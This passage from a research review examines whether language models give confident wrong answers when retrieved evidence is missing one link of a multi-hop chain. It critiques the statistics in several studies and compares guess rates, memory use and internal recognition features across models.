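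The fall at three facts held up better. All four Claude rows end at values not significantly above 0.5, which Lathkar treats as the most robust finding. But the third fact reveals the answer, so this is weak evidence about missing links.

### Held-out questions and other tests

Lathkar also tested for the inversion, without adding facts, on 200 three-hop questions from a different part of MuSiQue. PHC was 0.531 (*p* = 0.235), compared with 0.702 on the original 160. Lathkar calls this a weak positive replication because PHC was still above 0.5, and suggests that it dropped because the correct answers in the new set were shorter, averaging 1.3 tokens instead of 4.2. F1 is less reliable for short answers because a full sentence containing the correct answer scores close to zero, so the labels depend partly on phrasing.

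That explanation is plausible, but it also casts doubt on the labels in the original set, because the same scoring method produced them. By the formula above, the two values are about 2.9 standard errors apart, so the drop is probably not just noise. Either the labels greatly changed the result, or the inversion is much weaker outside the original sample.

In a larger test on 406 bridge questions from HotpotQA, PHC fell with added evidence instead of spiking. It was 0.444 with no added evidence, 0.405 with supporting sentences from the first document and 0.428 with sentences from both. Lathkar reports all three as non-significant and concludes that evidence amplifies confident error only on types of question where PHC is already above 0.5. But the *p*-value of 0.9996 for 0.405 comes from a test for values above 0.5. A test for values below 0.5 would give about 0.0004. On these questions,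 low confidence was a sign of a wrong answer, and it was a slightly more reliable sign when evidence was added.

HotpotQA's comparison questions showed a strong inversion of 0.686 in the main experiment. When Lathkar tried the injection test on them, PHC was 0.42 to 0.43 in all three conditions, so there was no inversion for added facts to change. Lathkar attributes the original result mainly to one part of the fuller measure, the coverage of names in the question, which the simpler measure lacks. The inversion on these questions therefore seems to depend on how the answers were scored.

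Lathkar also looked for the spike in step-by-step retrieval by running IRCoT with GPT-4o on the 160 questions. PHC fell from 0.575 to 0.557 after the first step, when the spike should have appeared, then rose to 0.566 and fell to 0.472. Lathkar attributes the missing spike to GPT-4o showing less inversion than Sonnet, and says Sonnet might still show it.

As indirect support, Lathkar points out that IRCoT with Claude models had an F1 of 0.192, below the 0.195 of plain retrieval. The 0.003 difference is very small, and in Lathkar's full results these figures are averages over four datasets, including one of single-step questions. They are therefore weak evidence about anchoring on three-hop questions.

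The last check measured agreement between answers instead of judging their wording. Lathkar sampled three answers per question from GPT-4o and measured how many words they shared. With one added fact, agreement rose by 0.027 on the 99 questions where the graph system had done better (*p* = 0.069) and by 0.003 on the other 61 (*p* = 0.88). Lathkar considers the test too small and estimates that it needed five samples per question or at least 220 questions.

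This is closer to the third claim than PHC is, because it measures how much confidence changed within each group. But Lathkar reports no test of whether the two changes differ, and a rise in one group with *p* = 0.069 and no clear rise in the other doesn't show that they do. The sorting of questions, which seems to follow Sonnet's results, also doesn't show which of GPT-4o's answers were wrong.

### When the level and the ranking move apart

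Average confidence and PHC can move in opposite directions, as Lathkar's comparison of answers with and without retrieved passages shows.

| Condition | Confidence where the graph system did better | Confidence on other questions | Gap | PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.016 | 0.575 |
| With passages | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.089 | 0.702 |

Across all the questions, passages lowered average confidence from about 0.88 to 0.58. A reader would have found the answers with passages much more hesitant, including on the questions where the system needed help. PHC rose only because the gap between the groups grew.

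Lathkar explains the gap by suggesting that a model hedges and cites more when passages support its answer, and keeps inventing confidently when they lack the missing link. It seems odd that good support would make a model hedge, but the scoring may partly explain it. The fuller measure counts "based on the context" as a sign of struggle, along with "I cannot determine", so a model loses confidence points for saying where its answer came from. If models cite their passages more often when the passages are useful, the scoring alone would lower confidence most on those questions and push PHC up.

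Adding one fact had the reverse effect. On the fuller measure, Sonnet's average confidence rose by 0.022 in the first group of questions, where the graph system had done better, and by 0.024 on the rest, while PHC fell from 0.616 to 0.589. Lathkar doesn't report average confidence on the simpler measure, where the spike appeared. Sonnet's reported results therefore never show higher confidence and a worse ranking on the same measure. Haiku's show both on the fuller measure, where confidence rose by 0.022 in the first group and fell by 0.006 in the second.

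Even these small rises may not reflect confidence. Both measures give higher scores to answers that contain names, and an added fact often gives the model a name to repeat. An answer that mentions Belfast because the prompt did will score as more specific, regardless of how the model interprets the rest of the chain.

The two Claude models also show that a model with a higher PHC isn't necessarily more confident in its wrong answers. In the main experiment, 86% of Haiku's wrong answers had confidence above 0.6, compared with 48% of Sonnet's. But Haiku had a lower PHC (0.582, compared with Sonnet's 0.702) because its confidence was high on both groups of questions.

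According to Lathkar's abstract, adding one fact increases the rate of confident wrong answers. The paper reports that rate by question length and by model, but not by the number of facts added.

The labels make PHC an even poorer measure of confidence in wrong answers. A question is labelled 0 when both systems fail completely, so the 61 questions with that label may include some the plain system got wrong, although Lathkar describes them as ones it got right. The plain system failed often. Only six of its answers to the 500 MuSiQue questions (1.2%) matched the correct answer exactly. Exact matching rejects a right answer inside a longer sentence, so more than six were probably right in substance. Even so, many of the 61 answers were probably wrong, so PHC partly compares one set of wrong answers with another.

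When Lathkar did use wrongness as the label, the inversion disappeared. Claude Haiku answered 400 multiple-choice medical questions without retrieved passages and got about half right. The chance that a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one was 0.518 for simple recall questions and 0.492 for those that needed several steps. Lathkar concludes that the inversion requires retrieved passages. This seems at odds with the MuSiQue results, where Sonnet's PHC was 0.594 without passages, which Lathkar took as a sign that models invent confidently from memory alone. The two tests used different models, questions and labels, any of which could explain the difference.

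### What a decisive experiment would measure

The first claim holds as long as the comparison is with text that doesn't help. The second holds for most of the measures researchers have tried. The third is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from search, misleading text, and a few hand-picked questions with true but partial evidence. The fourth has no good support. Lathkar's spike could be due to chance, it reverses on a second measure, and the labels don't identify wrong answers.

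A decisive experiment would give a model the same questions with no facts, one fact and two facts, without ever including the final answer. Researchers would grade every new answer instead of keeping the original labels. They would then compare confidence on the questions the model got wrong both before and after each fact was added, as Xuan and colleagues did for search. They would count the questions it declined separately. At least one measure of confidence should not depend on wording. A control condition would add a true but irrelevant sentence with as many names, to check that repeating a name does not itself raise the score.

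Testing the ranking as well would take many more questions than Lathkar used. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, an experiment would need about 1,300 three-hop questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.043.

A first test of the third claim may not need any new answers. Li and colleagues already have ten graded answers and a confidence score for every evidence state. They could select the questions on which all ten answers were wrong at all three stages (no facts, one fact and two facts) and check whether average confidence rose from each stage to the next. However, their score measures readiness to answer, not confidence in a finished answer.

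## Does the missing link come from the model's memory?

All three accounts assume that a model fills a missing link from parametric memory. Lathkar's account depends on this most, because it predicts that a model with little relevant memory will keep hedging. But a model could name a river in the clock question without remembering anything about Ada Renshaw or Harnby.

### Other ways to fill the gap

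Suppose the passages say that Renshaw founded the company, was born in Harnby and later opened a shop beside the Thames. A model that answers "the Thames" may have copied the only river mentioned, while one that answers "the River Harn" may have guessed from the town's name. If Harnby were a real town, a model might name its river when asked directly but fail to use that fact when it has to combine it with the others.

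| How the model fills the gap | What we should see |
|---|---|
| It recalls something about these people or places | Fewer unsupported answers when invented names replace familiar ones |
| It copies a name from the passages | Wrong answers that appear in the passages, whether or not the names are familiar |
| It guesses from the form of a name or question | Wrong answers that persist with invented names and change with their spelling |
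| It fails to join facts it knows | Errors on questions whose facts it can state one at a time |

Guessing from form also draws on training, since the model must have learned that towns are often named after rivers. But knowing this general pattern is different from remembering Harnby. The memory account differs from guessing from form only if it means that the model recalls something about the particular people or places in the question.

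Models do seem to copy from retrieved material. In Julka's Osireion example, the wrong pharaoh came from there. Lathkar's control had no retrieved passages to copy from, but the model could still have guessed from form.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) show in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* how easily a guess based on form can be mistaken for memory. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know the fact, or it may only associate the name with Sweden. To isolate the second case, they gave three older models prompts about made-up people. They kept plausible completions that ranked in a model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt and matched a known shortcut, such as the form of a name. Each model produced more than 8,000 such completions. No model can have memorised a fact about someone who doesn't exist, so an answer can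 be stable across rewordings even when the model has no memory of the person.

The two processes also rely on different parts of a model. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's internal activity and then restores it piece by piece to see which pieces the answer depends on. Exact recall depended heavily on the middle layers, while guesses and shortcuts depended on late layers at the last word of the prompt. The same method might show how a model fills a missing link, but they tested it only on short, single-fact prompts.

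### Real documents and their fictitious twins

A more direct test is to replace familiar names with invented ones. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemoReason* with 100 short texts on well-known topics, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles. They swapped the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers for fictitious ones but kept the wording and logic the same. Each text had 12 questions and ten fictitious versions. They tested nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

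A third of the questions ask for something the document doesn't contain, so the right response is "Cannot be determined". If models fill such gaps from memory, they should decline correctly more often when the document is fictitious, because they have nothing to recall. The table shows the change in the share of correct refusals, in percentage points, which should be positive if the memory explanation is right.

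| Model | Questions that need reasoning | Questions that need only a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −5.5 | −2.4 |

Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models rely on memory here, but say it isn't statistically significant. Even calling it a hint may overstate the evidence. The average change across the nine models is −0.3 points for reasoning questions and +0.5 for lookups. On the reasoning questions, the 95% interval excludes zero in the predicted direction for OLMo 3 7B Instruct and Gemma 4, but in the opposite direction for OLMo 3 7B Think.

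On unanswerable arithmetic questions, Claude's correct refusals fell by 5.3 points when the documents were fictitious (interval 1.7 to 9.5). Claude can't have remembered the answers it gave instead. It may have calculated them from numbers in the document, which would be closer to copying than to recall, but Tighidet and colleagues don't analyse where the unsupported answers came from.

The test is a strict one for the memory account. The prompt told models to use only the document and gave them the exact words for declining, so the test measures whether they rely on memory even when instructed not to. Li and colleagues, by contrast, encouraged guessing. The test's questions also weren't designed to lack exactly one hop of a chain.

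Memory did matter when the document contained the answer. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models were 6.5 to 8.1 points less accurate on the fictitious versions. Yet they rarely gave the real-world answer from memory, which accounted for only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to these questions. The invented names might have removed the cue for recall, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four of the models with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates changed. The rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

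Familiarity therefore seems to make a text easier to reason about without leading models to replace the answer on the page with a remembered one. Models could rely on recall more often when a link is missing, because the page then has no answer for them to use instead.

### Knowing both facts, one or neither

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models fail to use facts they can state when asked directly. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. In separate conversations, it also answers two yes/no questions about whether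 each man received the prize.

Those two answers show whether the model has learned both, one or neither of the facts needed. The table gives the share of wrong choices in each case.

| Model and setting | Knows both | Knows one | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 2.6% of 2,523 | 27.7% of 386 | 56.3% of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 19.0% of 2,233 | 39.9% of 667 | 36.0% of 25 |
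| GPT-5.2, high effort | 6.2% of 2,546 | 36.7% of 362 | 47.1% of 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 34.5% of 1,741 | 41.3% of 1,133 | 41.2% of 51 |

For Claude at high effort, missing one fact made an error about ten times as likely as missing none. This increase is the reliable part of the result. The 56.3% error rate with both facts missing is only nine errors in 16 questions, about what coin-flipping would produce, and at low effort the error rate was lower with both facts missing than with one missing.

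Missing facts don't explain every error. Claude correctly answered the yes/no questions about both facts in 66 of its 182 errors at high effort and in 424 of its 699 at low effort. Some of these errors may still involve a gap in memory, because a model can get a yes/no question right by luck. If Claude guessed whenever it lacked a fact, about as many guesses would be right as wrong, so several hundred of the 2,523 questions in the first column could include a lucky guess.

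When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, Claude made no errors at high effort and five at low effort. It could compare the facts when it was given them, so the difficulty was in retrieving them or applying them from memory. In all eight configurations, errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the better known, so a preference for the more famous name alone doesn't explain the models' errors.

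Models can also fail to use a fact that the prompt states. In a second test of 500 everyday choices, one question describes a tester waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery, then asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. One model wrongly chose to walk. Claude got 16.2% of these questions wrong and GPT-5.2 got 8.8% wrong. A wrong answer to a multi-hop question therefore doesn't prove that the model filled a gap, because it may have mishandled the evidence it had.

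On the scientist questions, wrong answers usually came with lower stated confidence than right ones. At high effort, Claude averaged 74 out of 100 when wrong and 88 when right. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat was the only exception among the eight configurations, averaging 85 either way. This counts against the idea that memory failures generally produce unusually confident errors. But Hu and colleagues don't break confidence down by how many facts the model could recall, so they can't show whether recalling one fact made it more confident than recalling neither. Their questions also came without passages and forced a choice between two names, so the "knows one" case only resembles partial evidence.

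### Incomplete context can suppress memory

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, found that a missing link did considerable harm even on questions that models could already answer, which suggests that models do not readily fill gaps from memory. They gave models questions together with facts from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and removed one fact on the path to the answer. The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge and to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither that knowledge nor the supplied facts supported an answer. The table covers only questions that each model had answered correctly with no context.

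| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 31.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

Both models lost roughly a third of the answers they had known, mostly by declining to answer. Llama answered only 81.1% of these questions correctly even with the complete set of facts, so the missing fact accounts for only about 13 of the 32 points it lost. Rayeed and colleagues found a smaller loss of this kind. The models they tested gave slightly fewer right answers with a family-only page than with no page.

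The models could often still recall the removed fact. When Pham and Tran had a model list what it knew before answering, it stated that fact in 50.7% of all cases and in 37.8% of the cases where it had answered wrongly without context. Adding such notes to their full answering system raised accuracy on the known questions to 79.1% for Qwen and 74.7% for Llama. In Lathkar's account, a confirmed fact activates related memories, but in this experiment the models left useful memories out of their answers until they were separately prompted for them.

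In the notes, recall and invention can also mix within one chain. When asked about the biologist Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, the model correctly named Niko Tinbergen in all six runs. In one run, it wrongly added that Tinbergen's own adviser was Karl von Frisch. The first link looks like memory, while the second could be a weak memory or a guess at a famous scientist in the same field.

Across all 675 questions in the test, removing one fact raised the share of wrong answers from 6.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 7.4% to 12.0% for Llama. With no context, Qwen was wrong on 44.6% and Llama on 39.4%. Partial evidence therefore led to far fewer wrong answers than no evidence, the opposite of what we would expect from the anchoring account. However, the no-context condition used different instructions, and a gap may be easier to spot in a short list of database facts than in several paragraphs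 of prose.

Pham and Tran also tested what happens when something false fills the gap. They replaced the facts leading to the answer with copies that pointed to a wrong answer. Qwen was wrong on 72.4% of the questions it had answered correctly without context, mainly because it copied the false fact. Llama declined 68.2% of the time. Copying can therefore override memory when the context contains a candidate in exactly the right place. Partial evidence has no such candidate, so a model that copies has to take a name from some other statement, as in the Osireion case.

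### Familiar names and the default refusal

Research on the internal workings of models offers a possible reason why they sometimes fill a gap from memory and sometimes don't. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that the model declines questions by default. Some of its features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, respond to familiar people and things. These features suppress the default and let the model answer. By altering them, the researchers could make the model invent facts about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name.

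Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names, and others on unknown ones. One pair distinguished "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine", and "12 Angry Men" from "20 Angry Men".

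They then changed the features to see whether the models' behaviour would change. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player the model had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

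A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact that a question asks for. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a case in which the model, prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Altering its recognition features still changed its behaviour, even though the stored fact was wrong. Recognising a name seems to let the model answer whether or not the answer is correct.

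This may explain why models guess confidently from partial evidence. If a passage named the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens as the clock company's founder, the familiar name might switch off the default refusal, even if the model couldn't name the river the question asks about. The unfamiliar "Ada Renshaw" would leave the refusal in place. On this reading, whether the model answers depends on how well known the name is, not on whether a passage has confirmed a fact about it.

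Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this inference, because their questions came without passages. The *MemoReason* results also give it little support, since familiar names did not consistently make models answer questions they should have refused.

An exploratory post, *Entity recognition as a selective modulator*, is closer to the case of partial evidence because it combines a familiar name with evidence in the prompt. Mary Mallon, known as "Typhoid Mary", was a cook who spread typhoid in New York. When her name appeared in a case description, Llama 3.1 moved isolation and quarantine to the top of its list of public health actions, regardless of the laboratory results. A remembered story can apparently outweigh the evidence supplied, but this result comes from only one name in one model.

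### Joining two facts inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku joins two remembered facts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model used the intermediate fact to work out its answer.

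If a passage can supply such a step, partial evidence might start the chain partway along. A model told that Billy Giles died in Belfast could activate Northern Ireland and then the pound sterling. A wrong intermediate step could lead to a fluent wrong answer in the same way, much as Lathkar describes with Clerkenwell and the Thames. But the Dallas question required no passages, and the model had both links in memory. We are again inferring that the result applies when half the chain is in the context and the model doesn't know one of the links.

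### Internal signs that a question has no answer

A model that fills a gap may still encode internally that information is missing. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* that the hidden states of earlier models (the numbers passed between their layers) often encoded whether a question was answerable, even when the model answered an unanswerable one. A more recent post on Llama 3.1 8B, *Abstention geometry*, reports that the model represents a question's answerability separately from its tendency to decline to answer.

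If the same holds for a single missing hop, some confident guesses would come from models detecting a gap but failing to act on it. This would fit the view that training rewards guessing. It wouldn't show where the guess came from, because a model that detects a gap could still fill it by recall, by copying or from the form of a name.

### How far the memory account holds

Memory is better established as a source of correct links than of wrong ones. Pham and Tran removed facts that models could often state unaided, so recall can complete some chains. The evidence that memory also supplies wrong links is mostly indirect. The studies of models' internals show how a familiar name could trigger a false answer, but they didn't use partial evidence. The comparison of real with fictitious documents found no consistent difference in how often models answered unanswerable questions. Remembered associations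 could still plausibly supply many wrong links, but none of these studies traced a confident wrong answer from partial evidence back to a particular memory, and copying or guessing from form could produce many of the same answers.

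## Do more capable models do this more or less?

If models supply at least some of the missing links from memory, those that have memorized more should behave differently from those that have memorized less. But it isn't obvious whether they should fill gaps more often or less often.

On Lathkar's view, better models make the problem worse, because larger models have memorised more links between people, places and things and can use them to build false chains that match fragments of the retrieved passages. For example, a model that has memorised a lot about English clockmaking can give Ada Renshaw a believable birthplace in Clerkenwell instead of a vague guess.

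On the other hand, a model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill. If it learns only that Billy Giles died in Belfast, it can correctly work out that the currency there is the pound sterling. It may also be better at noticing that a passage about Renshaw's career never mentions a birthplace. Both arguments could be true of the same model, which would then invent fewer links but sound more confident about each one.

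### Lathkar's ranking of five models

Lathkar compared five models on three-hop MuSiQue questions using PHC, which measures how well a plain retrieval system's confidence predicts that a graph system did better. Lathkar ranked the models' capability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

| Model | Arena rating | Questions | PHC | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.6 |
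|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1042 | 32 | 0.438 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1179 | 160 | 0.582 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 1285 | 77 | 0.527 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1294 | 160 | 0.702 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1350 | 160 | 0.731 | Not reported |

PHC rises with the rating, except that Haiku and GPT-4o are the wrong way round. The rank correlation is therefore high. With *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks:

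ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9

Lathkar gives a *p*-value of 0.037, which matches a standard approximation that is unreliable for five data points. An exact test, which isn't in the paper, gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.083. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. Five of those orders agree with the ratings at least as well as the observed order does, and another five agree equally well with the reverse of the ratings, which makes 10 out of 120. The correlation is also fragile. If GPT-4o's rating had been ten points higher, it would have ranked above Sonnet and the correlation would have been 0.7.

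Llama's PHC, the lowest score, comes from only 32 questions. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.64. The three Claude models can be compared more reliably because they answered the same 160 questions with the same passages and labels. The gap between Haiku and Sonnet is about two standard errors even if we treat the two scores as independent, while the gap between Sonnet and Opus is only about half a standard error.

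But the gap between Haiku and Sonnet nearly disappeared in Lathkar's own injection experiment, where the two models had almost the same PHC on the fuller confidence measure before any facts were added. On the simpler measure, Llama, the lowest-rated model, had the same PHC as Sonnet. GPT-4o's rank also depends on the measure. When it rated its own confidence from 1 to 5, its PHC was 0.730, almost the same as Opus's in the table.

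### Confident errors and a model's style

Lathkar concludes that upgrading a model without changing the rule for when to search again will let through more errors made with high confidence. The last column of the table suggests the opposite for an upgrade from Haiku to Sonnet. A system that flagged every answer with confidence of 0.6 or less would have caught about half of Sonnet's wrong answers but only one in seven of Haiku's. It would also have flagged many of Sonnet's right answers, and PHC is sensitive to this. Llama had the smallest share of confident errors, so the share doesn't consistently fall as capability rises.

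Much of this may be a matter of style, since Haiku hedges less than Sonnet. Lathkar's usual rule of searching again when confidence is low would have triggered a new search for 30% of Haiku's answers and 72% of Sonnet's. The two models agreed on only 46% of these decisions, compared with about 42% expected by chance at those rates. Lathkar suggests that GPT-4o's low PHC could come from training that improved its calibration, which would mean that training can outweigh capability.

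Ranking the models by accuracy gives yet another order. With plain retrieval, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.437 over four datasets, Llama 0.292, Sonnet 0.195 and Haiku 0.137, though on samples of different sizes. Llama 3.1 8B is unlikely to be better than Sonnet 4.6 at answering questions, so the Claude models probably lost points for writing longer answers, which could also affect their PHC.

### Whether weaker models need more facts

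Lathkar claims that a weaker model needs more confirmed facts before it commits to a guess. The evidence is that Haiku's PHC peaks later than Sonnet's on the simpler measure. The claim doesn't fit well with the proposed threshold of floor(*n*/3), which depends only on the length of the chain and so puts the spike at one fact for every model on three-hop questions.

A bigger problem is that the claim depends on Sonnet's labels. With two facts, Haiku may have correctly answered many of the questions on which the graph system had beaten Sonnet. The choice of labels can change PHC more than the added facts do. Llama's PHC fell much further when the labels came from its own answers than Haiku's rose at two facts, though Llama's lower score came from far fewer questions and a separate run.

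Llama's PHC was still 0.583 with all three facts. Lathkar says this is because a weaker model needs more than three facts to override its memory. But a three-hop question has only three facts, and the last one gives the answer, so a missing fact can't be what kept Llama's PHC above 0.5.

### One model family at three sizes

Models from different developers differ in many ways besides capability. Rayeed and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the same medical questions. The table shows their results when a page named only the family of the correct disease.

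| Parameters | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers right | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.4% | 55.8% | 9.8% | 38% | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 7 billion | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% | 59% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 14 billion | 24.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 58% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Both predictions held here. The 14-billion-parameter model made less than a third as many errors as the smallest model, but it gave its wrong answers with near certainty. Overconfidence also grew with size. Across all of a model's answers, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 26 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 35 at 7 billion and 40 at 14 billion.

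Nearly all the reduction in errors came between the two smaller sizes, because the larger of the two declined to answer more often, not because it had more knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter model's confidence was also a poor guide to which answers to trust, since a right answer had a 0.59 chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one. For example, when a page said that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia, the 7-billion-parameter model picked the correct subtype and the 14-billion-parameter model picked a wrong one. Each gave its choice a probability that rounded to 1.00.

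These figures don't show that the partial evidence caused the errors. Rayeed and colleagues point out that the 14-billion-parameter model declined 85.6% of the time when the page named neither the disease nor its family, but only 58.6% when it named the family. They count this as evidence that a larger model doesn't solve the problem. But the two percentages cover different questions, and the model was less likely to decline the second set even without a page.

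Most of the difference disappears when each question is compared with itself, with and without its page. On this test, a family name measurably affected only the smallest Qwen model, lowering its abstention by 8.4 points relative to an uninformative page (*p* = 0.027). Abstention fell by 1.1 points in the 7-billion-parameter model (*p* = 0.82) and rose by 5.3 points in the 14-billion-parameter model (*p* = 0.29).

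The larger models aren't immune, though. In the test with edited pages, the 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer 70.0% of the time when the sentences naming the disease were removed, but only 43.8% of the time when the family's name replaced the disease's. Rayeed and colleagues report this test only for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the 14-billion-parameter model would also have declined less often.

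### Whether larger models judge their evidence better

A stronger model might at least be better at detecting when the evidence is sufficient to answer. One way to check is to compare models on the correlation Li and colleagues measured between changes in confidence and changes in success.

Before any extra training, model size made little difference to confidence based on token probabilities. On MuSiQue, the correlation was 0.34 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.27 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.43 for Kimi K2.6. Qwen3.8-27B did no better than Qwen3.5-4B, although it answered more questions correctly (31% compared with 25%, averaged over all evidence states).

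By contrast, when the models had to state their probability of answering correctly, the correlation rose with capability on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Exam diagnosis cases | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Hospital diagnosis cases | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Whether a larger model judges its evidence better depends partly on how we ask it. These comparisons between models are rough because each model's confidence is checked against its own success rates, which is why Li and colleagues compare methods only within a single model. The 27-billion-parameter model also belongs to a later generation than the two smaller Qwen models, so size isn't the only difference between them.

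Larger models seem better able to judge evidence than their untrained confidence suggests. After Li and colleagues trained each model to predict its own success, the correlation on MuSiQue reached 0.72 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.61 for the 4-billion one. They also trained the Qwen models to predict how often Kimi K2.6 would succeed. The 27-billion model matched or beat Kimi's own trained estimates on the Brier score for all three datasets, while the 4-billion model did much worse.

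Rayeed and colleagues found that their largest Qwen2.5 model was the most overconfident, but in this study Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three datasets. One team measured confidence in a chosen option and the other measured readiness to answer. Still, the results give reason to doubt that overconfidence always grows with size.

### Similar sizes, very different guessing

The developer often matters more than the size. To compare models across tests, it helps to calculate a guess rate, which is the share of the questions a model doesn't get right on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining:

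guess rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

The table applies this to three sets of results. The first comes from Rayeed and colleagues, and its pages name only the disease family. The other two come from Joren and colleagues. One covers MuSiQue questions with their usual paragraphs, some sufficient and some not, and the other covers the 52 questions that people labelled as having insufficient context.

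| Test | Model | Right | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family-only page | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 34% | 85% |
| Family-only page | Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 25% |
| Family-only page | OLMo 2 7B | 37% | 71% |
| Family-only page | Granite 3.1 8B | 30% | 38% |
| Family-only page | Qwen2.5 14B | 24% | 23% |
| MuSiQue paragraphs | Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 33% |
| MuSiQue paragraphs | Mistral 3 7B | 29% | 83% |
| Insufficient context | Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 38% |
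| Insufficient context | GPT-4o | 23% | 20% |
| Insufficient context | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 40% |
| Insufficient context | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 45% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 3 7B are nearly the same size, but Mistral guessed two and a half times as often. The guess rates of Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B were almost as far apart. Gemma 2 27B guessed about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model.

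On the larger sets that Joren and colleagues labelled automatically, Gemma gave many more wrong answers than the commercial models when the context was insufficient, except on HotpotQA. The commercial models' clearest advantage was with sufficient context, where they usually answered correctly while the open-weight models often made mistakes or declined to answer. But a model that answers better with complete evidence isn't necessarily more careful when the evidence is incomplete.

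Size doesn't predict how strongly retrieved text affects a model either. On MuSiQue, retrieval lowered abstention by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Mistral, and 3 to 81 across the commercial models.

All of those models are old, but the leading models of late 2026 differ even more. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, publishes guess rates of this kind for a test called AA-Omniscience. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

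These are all highly capable models, so capability can't explain a range from 4% to 59%. However, AA-Omniscience measures guessing when a model doesn't know a fact and has no passages to help, not when it has partial evidence. Gemini 4 Argon might still guess if it had two of three facts, and GPT-6.2 Astra might notice that the third was missing.

### Training models to reason

Many recent models get extra training in working through a problem at length before answering. This makes them more capable, but its effect on guessing may differ from that of greater size or knowledge.

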